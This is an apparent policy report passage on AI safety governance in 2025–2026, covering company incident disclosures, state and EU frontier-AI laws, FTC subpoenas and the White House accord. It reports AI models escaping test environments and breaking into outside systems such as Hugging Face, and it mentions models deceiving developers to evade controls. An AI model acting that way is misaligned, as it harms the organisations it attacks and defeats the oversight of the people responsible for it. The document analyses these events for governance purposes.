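OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their models' misconduct. In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents under a new system for reporting misalignment, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). By mid-October it had published 19. After Anthropic's models broke into outside computer systems during tests, the company judged their behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Outsiders can use such reports as evidence against the company, so a firm interested only in its image would avoid producing them.

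A less visible addition came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on safety policy, the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. This closed part of a gap in version 3.0, which let Anthropic choose its own reviewers and required them only in rare cases. The policy has kept changing, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

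### Ignored warnings at OpenAI

The New York Times published an investigation of OpenAI on 29 September, a day after news broke that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the version in The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked outside organisations. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

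The investigation also found that independent researchers had discovered flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' messages, the company's internal code and users' conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers said that OpenAI at first dismissed their reports. In 2023 the company had promised the White House that it would reward outsiders who reported flaws, but rewards do little good if the company ignores the reports.

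OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took all safety concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them and acted promptly on flaws that researchers reported. He also said that OpenAI needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation. His reply, as summarized there, does not explain why executives had put the schedule ahead of the employees' request.

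Days later, David Robinson, who had helped write OpenAI's framework and had overseen the safety reports for twelve major releases, agreed with the employees. After resigning, he wrote that the company rushed from one launch to the next without the caution he thought necessary, according to *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. Former employees may have grievances, but the emails, which date from before the incidents, describe the same problem.

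### Why the companies added oversight

The critics' claim is consistent with companies adding oversight because a law requires it or because they fear one is coming. Oversight added out of conscience would be evidence against the claim, because the company would not have needed a law. Oversight added to protect a reputation, limit liability or sell shares is mixed evidence. These motives can lead companies to add oversight without a safety statute, but they may not lead them to add enough.

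OpenAI's conduct before and after the attacks is the best test of whether the company acted from conscience. It had its employees' warnings for months but kept to its release schedule. After its models attacked outsiders and the public found out, it cancelled a release and slowed development. If conscience had been the main reason, the warnings should have had more effect. But the attacks also gave executives new information, and people who had thought the risk was small may have changed their minds. Anthropic's decision to strengthen its trust is better evidence of conscience because it came before the summer's incidents. However, it also came two months after the company was criticized for dropping its promise to pause.

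OpenAI's concern for its reputation explains the timing well, because the incidents had made safety a public issue and the company needed to reassure customers and keep its staff. It explains the published incident reports less well, because they made the company look worse. According to 杨, OpenAI has had the most incidents of worrying behaviour of any AI company, though this ranking may partly reflect how many it disclosed. OpenAI may have expected journalists to find the incidents anyway and decided that disclosing them itself would do less damage.

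Liability also became a larger concern. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicts that anyone who sues OpenAI over harm from its models will use the ignored warnings as their main evidence, and that punitive damages will be high. That risk gives a company a strong reason to act on the next warning. It also gives managers a reason to discourage employees from putting warnings in writing, so liability could make internal oversight better or worse.

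The evidence on planned share sales is mixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A company about to sell shares has good reason to disclose its risks, but disclosure doesn't make a model safer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions," which suggests he expected public shareholders to make caution harder. At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who might also want its models kept under control.

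State law explains only part of the change. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report critical incidents, which may have encouraged the companies to keep better records. But OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote separate documents to comply with such laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's voluntary framework covers practices beyond current legal requirements. Gallagher considers Anthropic's legal document much thinner than its voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The laws may also encourage companies to keep their most ambitious promises out of the documents that a state can enforce.

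Fear of new law would fit the economic models, in which a company promises more as a law becomes more likely. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into both companies that summer, and OpenAI shelved its model shortly before the White House accord, which left room for future "laws or regulations". But the accord mainly endorsed self-policing, so the federal threat was real but modest. In February, Anthropic had cited the weakness of that threat as a reason for loosening its policy.

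The claim predicts the effects of state law and of the fear of new law, and both probably played some part. It does not predict an important role for reputation or liability, but the timing fits reputation and liability at least as well as it fits law. At OpenAI, though, all of these pressures became strong only after its models had attacked other organisations. Two employees had asked for better monitoring before the attacks, and the company's promises and concern for its reputation were not enough to get it.

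## From 2025: states and the European Union turn safety frameworks into law

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which companies had begun publishing voluntarily in 2023. The European Union has backed similar duties with much larger fines. These laws are the strongest evidence against displacement, because they would have been less likely if promises usually kept legislators from acting. But they don't settle the question. Displacement can also weaken or delay a law, and legislators removed from the state bills several duties that most companies had never promised to accept.

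### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (Inside Global Tech, *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation*, 2025).

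These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Developers must follow the framework, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

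Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through a records request. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

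Most of these duties have a voluntary forerunner.

| Duty under SB 53 | Earlier promise | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Company frameworks from 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 | Fines, and a deadline for explaining changes |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | White House commitments of 2023 | The duty also binds developers that never signed |
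| Report critical safety incidents | White House promise to share information about dangers | A deadline, and a definition of what to report |
| Protect employees who report dangers | None in the White House or Seoul commitments | Employees can sue over retaliation |

Legislators deliberately borrowed from companies' voluntary practices. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature describes publishing a framework as a practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily. It adds that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was therefore necessary. Wildeford recommends a similar sequence, in which companies try a practice and legislators then require it of everyone.

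Newsom's veto also led to the new bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts Newsom had convened, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding transparency duties to SB 53 based on that report.

Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. It said SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed, and warned that without such a law, companies might have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic, which had a voluntary framework itself, was using the critics' argument about incentives to support putting those practices into law.

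### What legislators removed

The July version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030 and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. According to a committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025), legislators removed both provisions "to address opposition concerns". They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the computing threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

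Most of the provisions that survived were ones companies had already promised to follow. Few companies had promised outside audits of whether they followed their frameworks, and legislators dropped that requirement. This fits the survey experiments on voluntary programmes, which suggested that promises help a law that matches them but hinder a stricter one.

But companies would probably have lobbied against audits even if they had never promised anything, so we can't conclude that their promises caused the removal. There is better evidence that one company tried to substitute voluntary measures for state regulation. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 as enacted contains no such general exemption.

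### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amend it in 2026. She had proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025).

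The amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, so a first violation carries up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones up to $3 million instead of $30 million, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. Unlike earlier drafts, the final law does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

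In other ways New York went further than California. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish safety plans and model reports, and developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. The law also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, and pay fees that cover the office's costs (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). With its own income and rulemaking power, the office can tighten the details without waiting for the legislature.

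Illinois restored audits in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The act requires a framework, model reports, incident reports and a yearly audit by an independent third party. The disclosure and whistleblower provisions start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties for large developers start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the delay gives auditors about a year and a half to build expertise.

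Illinois legislators finished work on the bill in May 2026, before OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were known to have broken into outside systems and before any company had promised an audit under the White House accord. They therefore imposed a duty that most developers had not volunteered for, without a public disaster pressuring them to act. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that voluntary commitments displace oversight.

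Wilson Sonsini describes the audit as a check of compliance with the act's framework requirements, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed a weak framework. Similarly, the chemical industry's auditors could certify a heavily polluting plant if it had a good management system. An auditor would still catch an AI company that ignored its own rules, which nobody outside the company can reliably do now.

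### The EU's rules and code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if it considers the model just as capable. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

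The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies, researchers and campaigners. Companies choose whether to sign it. Those that sign can use the code to show that they are meeting their legal duties, and the rest must show this another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both companies. The White House commitments were not backed by a law of this kind.

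The safety chapter requires each signatory to write a framework with risk levels and safeguards, and to send the Commission a report on a model before releasing it. It also generally requires outside evaluators, unless the provider can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe or cannot find anyone qualified. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some less urgent harms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the state laws, the code and the Seoul commitments, and finds that they overlap heavily in the practices they set out for developers and differ more in whom they cover.

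| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a covered model | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Regular outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
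| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general can seek fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines differ far more than the duties. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million in Europe and $1 million for a single violation in California. In the earlier example, an AI company's board expected to lose $2 million on an audit, so a $1 million fine would not change its mind even if it were certain to be caught. The American fines are too small to have much effect on their own, though several violations could add up, and a public finding could drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit.

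### Did the companies write their own law?

Critics can fairly object that SB 53 lets a company choose the commitments it must keep. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard a model must meet before release, and that developers write most of the required disclosures themselves. If a company's framework allows a dangerous release, SB 53 requires only that the company has disclosed that the framework allows it.

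Another gap appeared in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law treats a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the break-in but did, so in this case the public learned more from voluntary reporting than from reporting required by law.

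Wiener told Pho that California should have adopted his earlier bill. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or under evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face incident and little else. But OpenAI was proposing to strengthen a law it had opposed, which an industry using promises to avoid regulation would have little reason to do.

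Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way to learn what a stricter law should require. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) weigh the risks of legislating too early against those of waiting. They recommend letting companies design their own precautions, requiring them to publish the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. They say that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Some of the contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that receives the incident reports, so they have both experience of the subject and an interest in it.

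A second reply is that a low standard still binds the companies that were not meeting it. If xAI again broke its own framework with a model above the threshold, California's attorney general could sue the company, whereas in August 2025 nobody could penalise it under a safety law.

The standard was also only partly the companies' work. SB 53's sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The companies supplied the idea of a framework, and their lobbying then helped remove some of what the sponsors had added.

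The best reply would be evidence that weak laws grow stronger, and some has begun to appear. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up two new laws on auditing. SB 813 lets the state accredit independent auditors, and AB 1405 creates a registry of them from 2029. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor, although Moses notes that a court can consider an SB 813 audit if someone later sues the developer. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented recommendations that go much further. Under them, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, independent testing would be compulsory from training to deployment, and officials could order an emergency shutdown.

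The legislature may not adopt these recommendations. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. The recommendations also followed a series of break-ins, so they are weaker evidence than the Illinois audits are that a modest law leads to a stricter one without an accident in between.

### Models below the legal threshold

A statute has to define what it covers, and technology can move outside that definition, a limit that voluntary commitments can avoid. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, so developers can now build a more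 capable model with the same amount of computing.

Whether SB 53 covers those models depends on the total computing used to train them. Davis Polk's *California governor signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the law adds the computing used in later work on a model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to that of the original training run. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text and another 4 × 10^25 to teach it to reason and write code. Neither stage reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model.

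Anthropic's figure appears to include the second stage, without which it would mean little. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that the total covers reinforcement learning and other later training. By that count, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not frontier models under California law, or under the New York and Illinois laws that use the same threshold.

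Anthropic itself is still likely to be covered. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, which must publish a framework and protect whistleblowers. But the duty to publish a report at release and the main definitions of a reportable incident apply only to models above that threshold. Nesov guesses that several Opus models, including Opus 4.6, were below it. If he is right, California did not require the report Anthropic produced on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, or any other report on that model.

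The European threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American limit, so it would catch many of these models, such as one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. It may still miss some, because Kaplan did not say how far below the American limit each model was. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. A regulator may thus have hundreds of models to supervise and still miss a highly capable one that a developer trained efficiently.

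Developers can also shift computing from one model to another. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, so much of the computing behind its abilities was used to train the large one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that rules often fail to account for distillation, synthetic data and other newer methods. It reports that when the EU drafted its Act, the initial training on text used 90% to 99% of the total computing. The Act's preamble counts the generation of synthetic data, while SB 53 doesn't mention it. Neither gives a simple rule for how much of the large model's training to count toward the small one.

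California's legislators foresaw some of this and wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need another law. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's technology department to recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions. But only the legislature can act on the advice. It cut a power for the attorney general from the bill, though even that power might not have covered the computing threshold.

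A lower threshold has disadvantages too. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that broader coverage would produce paperwork that hides the real risks. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have been discussing another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before later training. Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits based partly on this measure and promise not to cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit. One is that, by definition, it ignores everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. Companies could test such a limit voluntarily before any legislature relies on it, which defenders of voluntary commitments say is the purpose of making them.

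### When a broken promise is deceptive

Companies outside these statutes can still face a penalty for breaking a promise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. If a developer advertises a safety test it doesn't run, its claim could meet that definition.

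The FTC has used this power against broken promises about privacy. It accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their data. In 2012 the company accepted an order forbidding further misrepresentations but paid no fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. This sequence is typical because the FTC generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement of this kind. An AI company that broke a safety promise would probably receive an order first and face large fines only if it violated that order.

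The FTC is now investigating AI developers. In *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, Walker (2026) reported the inquiry at the end of September, as previously undisclosed security incidents were coming to light. In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Curi (2026), relying on an unnamed source, reported that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's account, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the FTC requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies in subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. CBS News also reported the demands in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

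The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. It has not accused either company of deception. A deception case would be difficult because the commission would have to show that a promise, such as one about testing for biological weapons, mattered to people choosing a chatbot. Many promises are also worded so loosely that a company can argue it kept them.

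### Do penalties make companies promise less?

The FTC can punish a company more easily for making a misleading promise than for saying nothing, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to say less. SB 53 creates a similar incentive, because a developer that provides only nine of the ten safeguards promised in its legally required framework has broken the law, while one that promises five and provides them all has complied.

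Some evidence fits this worry. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with these laws. It also loosened its voluntary policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, mainly its rivals' conduct. Companies' frameworks were already vague before California could fine anyone under SB 53, so fear of that law cannot be the main cause of the vagueness.

The statutes also limit how far a company can retreat from its commitments. Previously, a developer worried about liability could choose not to publish a framework. California now requires large developers to publish one that covers specified subjects, including how they test for catastrophic risks and protect their model weights, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those subjects. The EU's code is much more detailed, so a signatory has less room to comply with a few general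 sentences. Penalties for broken promises are therefore most likely to discourage ambitious promises under laws that don't specify what a company must promise, such as American consumer law.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Companies that failed to stop a state law could still hope for federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Unlike displacement, pre-emption removes rules that a legislature has already passed. In 2025, Government Technology reported that Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's main spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

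Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed other agencies in the order to look for ways to use federal funding and regulation against those laws. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Moses expects that any substantive safety standard in California would face this kind of federal opposition.

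New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and Illinois modelled its own on both. This makes the usual argument for pre-emption, that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules, less persuasive for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states anyway. However, New York brought its law closer to California's partly by cutting its fines by 90%.

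The federal threat can also weaken state laws without a court ruling or an act of Congress. State legislators who expect a challenge have a reason to prefer disclosure rules that companies already accept, and the bills that Congress took up in the autumn of 2026 add to that pressure. If the state laws no longer applied and nothing replaced them, the companies' frameworks would become voluntary promises again in the United States, and consumer-protection law would be the main way to punish a company that broke one.

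## September to December 2026: the White House accord and the bills in Congress

By the summer of 2026, Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Several developers then disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, had entered other organisations' computer systems. Members of both parties responded with bills, and on 29 September six companies promised the White House that they would police themselves. Reporters followed the Senate's negotiations closely that month, so the order of events is clear enough to test whether the promises displaced a law.

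### Break-ins during testing

Members of Congress responded to the July break-in at Hugging Face by introducing a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act within days, according to The Framework (2026), a policy podcast. Anthropic later reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

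These accidents happened while the developers were testing the models. An inspection shortly before release, or a law that applies only at release, would come too late to prevent one.

### A confidential review before release

The federal government was already examining some models before release. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, and the administration drew up a voluntary arrangement to support it. The administration kept the terms confidential, so much of what the public knows comes from people who objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) describes a process in which the government gets "priority access" to frontier models and reviews them before wider deployment. The advocacy group's 27 co-signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans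 for Prosperity on the right.

They accepted that national security might justify withholding some details, but they wanted the government to publish its standards, requirements and review procedures. They gave three reasons. Whoever saw a model first might be able to keep it from the public. If only the largest companies knew the rules, smaller and open-source developers would be at a disadvantage. And Congress could hardly write a good law on the subject without knowing what the administration was already doing.

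It isn't clear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. A proposed licensing law would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, companies already behave as though they need permission, and the arrangement is state supervision without a statute, like the SEC's programme for investment banks. Staff in that programme doubted that they could make Bear Stearns raise more capital. A president could also end the reviews without asking Congress.

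This complicates the critics' claim, because a voluntary commitment can give the state a role in checking companies. But while the terms are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers are strict or only get an early look.

### Four layers of control

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Trump signed the accord with the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign.

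The text begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company then promises four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
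- an internal team that checks whether these controls are working as intended and makes sure that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls are working as intended;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a model under test finds a way onto the internet. A monitoring program should detect this and raise an alarm. The internal team and the auditor should already have checked, separately, that the program can detect such events, and the board committee should have heard if it failed either check. If one group misses or plays down a fault, the board can still learn of it from another.

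The companies had not jointly promised this much before. The 2023 commitments did not mention an auditor, and few developers had since promised an outside review of whether they followed their own frameworks. The new controls also apply during training, so they could catch a misbehaving model long before its release.

### What the accord leaves open

A company that breaks these promises faces no penalty under the accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to tell the public what the auditor found. The company must fix any problems, but the text sets no deadline and does not require the company to hold back a model in the meantime.

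The phrase "as intended" also limits what an audit can show. Suppose a company designs its monitoring to examine one in ten of its agents' sessions. An auditor who confirms this can report that the control is working as intended, although nobody is watching the other nine. To catch that weakness, the auditor would need a standard for judging whether the company's intentions were good enough. The accord leaves standards to the signatories, who agreed to meet regularly to write them.

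The accord also does not specify who may serve as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then review its own work, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its report. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties, explain their methods and submit to outside review of their own work. She runs a firm that sells accredited audits, so stricter requirements might bring her business, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the accord.

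Her article also gives some evidence for the defenders' view. The American accountants' professional body has begun offering its standard security examination together with a certificate for AI agents that requires new technical tests every quarter. Desai calls this promising, but adds that better methods cannot make an audit credible unless the auditors are competent and independent. The auditing profession may therefore develop some of the missing standards itself, although a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor.

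On future law, the signatories agreed only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and that they would carry them out whether or not a law required it. In 2023 the White House had called the companies' commitments a first step and said new laws would be necessary. The 2026 accord still allows for a law but no longer treats one as the goal.

### Dates, but none for finishing an audit

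The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. Stan sets out the schedule, which lists Musk's company as SpaceX instead of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
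| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check that the company is complying |

None of these dates is a deadline for an auditor to finish its work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor does not begin until summer. The last item is weaker still, because the companies agreed only to aim for the meeting. The order is also awkward, since companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess.

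The schedule still supports the defenders' argument about speed. Just over nine weeks after the signing, officials had made a general promise specific enough for outsiders to check whether a company has named an auditor. Illinois is the only state to require yearly audits of large developers, and its requirement does not take effect until January 2028. If the companies' auditors start early in 2027, they could finish a first round before then. But Illinois can seek fines from a company that skips its audit, and the White House has given itself no such power.

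### Can the companies police themselves?

Basu reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump argues that an industry divided over safety can still govern itself. The nuclear operators' institute, INPO, offers some evidence for this, but it sent its own teams to inspect every plant, whereas each AI company will choose and pay its own auditor. INPO was also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the accord gives no agency a comparable role.

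Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. That was partly true, because their leaders personally signed a short list of duties, and a director, an employee or a journalist can now ask who the auditor is and what the board committee has heard. But responsibility usually also means paying for failures, and the accord doesn't make any company pay for harm its models cause. Basu thought Sacks was treating the matter as finished, but two months later the administration went back to the companies to ask for dates.

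Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Cooperation can teach officials things that an adversarial inspector would not learn. But a government can both cooperate and regulate, as it does in aviation, where the threat of FAA penalties encourages airline employees to report their own mistakes.

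The central objection comes from Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that the accord leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord's lack of standards and the freedom it gives companies to choose an auditor support this objection. The best reply is that Congress had no agreed alternative in September, so a loosely defined audit has to be compared with no audit. Even a narrow audit would bring an outsider into the company who might notice problems outside the audit's scope. Wheeler's objection is therefore a stronger argument for going beyond the accord than for refusing to sign it.

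A coalition of advocacy groups had made a broader case to the Senate on 16 September, two weeks before the signing. In a letter on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and others welcomed the companies' recent promises of transparency as a step forward, but objected that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." The groups asked Congress for standards that the government would set and enforce, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

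These activist groups knew about the companies' promises and still asked for strict rules. In the survey experiments of Malhotra and colleagues, by contrast, modest voluntary steps reduced support for strict rules. But the groups are not a representative sample, since an organisation that found the promises sufficient would not have signed the letter.

The most serious objection to the coalition's plan concerns who would control the regulator. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, agrees with Trump in opposing a new AI agency. He argues that the companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator under White House control. The pre-release reviews give some reason for concern, because a mandatory version could have the same faults. A week before the Senate letter, many of the same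 groups had complained that officials were examining models in secret, under rules that could favour the largest companies.

That risk is more a reason to design a regulator carefully, with published standards and a right of appeal, than to do without one. Gadinis's alternative also needs some way to make companies accept the standards, because without a law, a developer that dislikes an independent body's rules can ignore them.

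Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". Defenders of voluntary commitments make the same argument, that a promise now makes a stronger rule possible later. But nothing in the accord's text commits anyone to a next step. Whether it led to stronger rules or took their place depends on what happened to the bills.

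### The Senate talks stalled first

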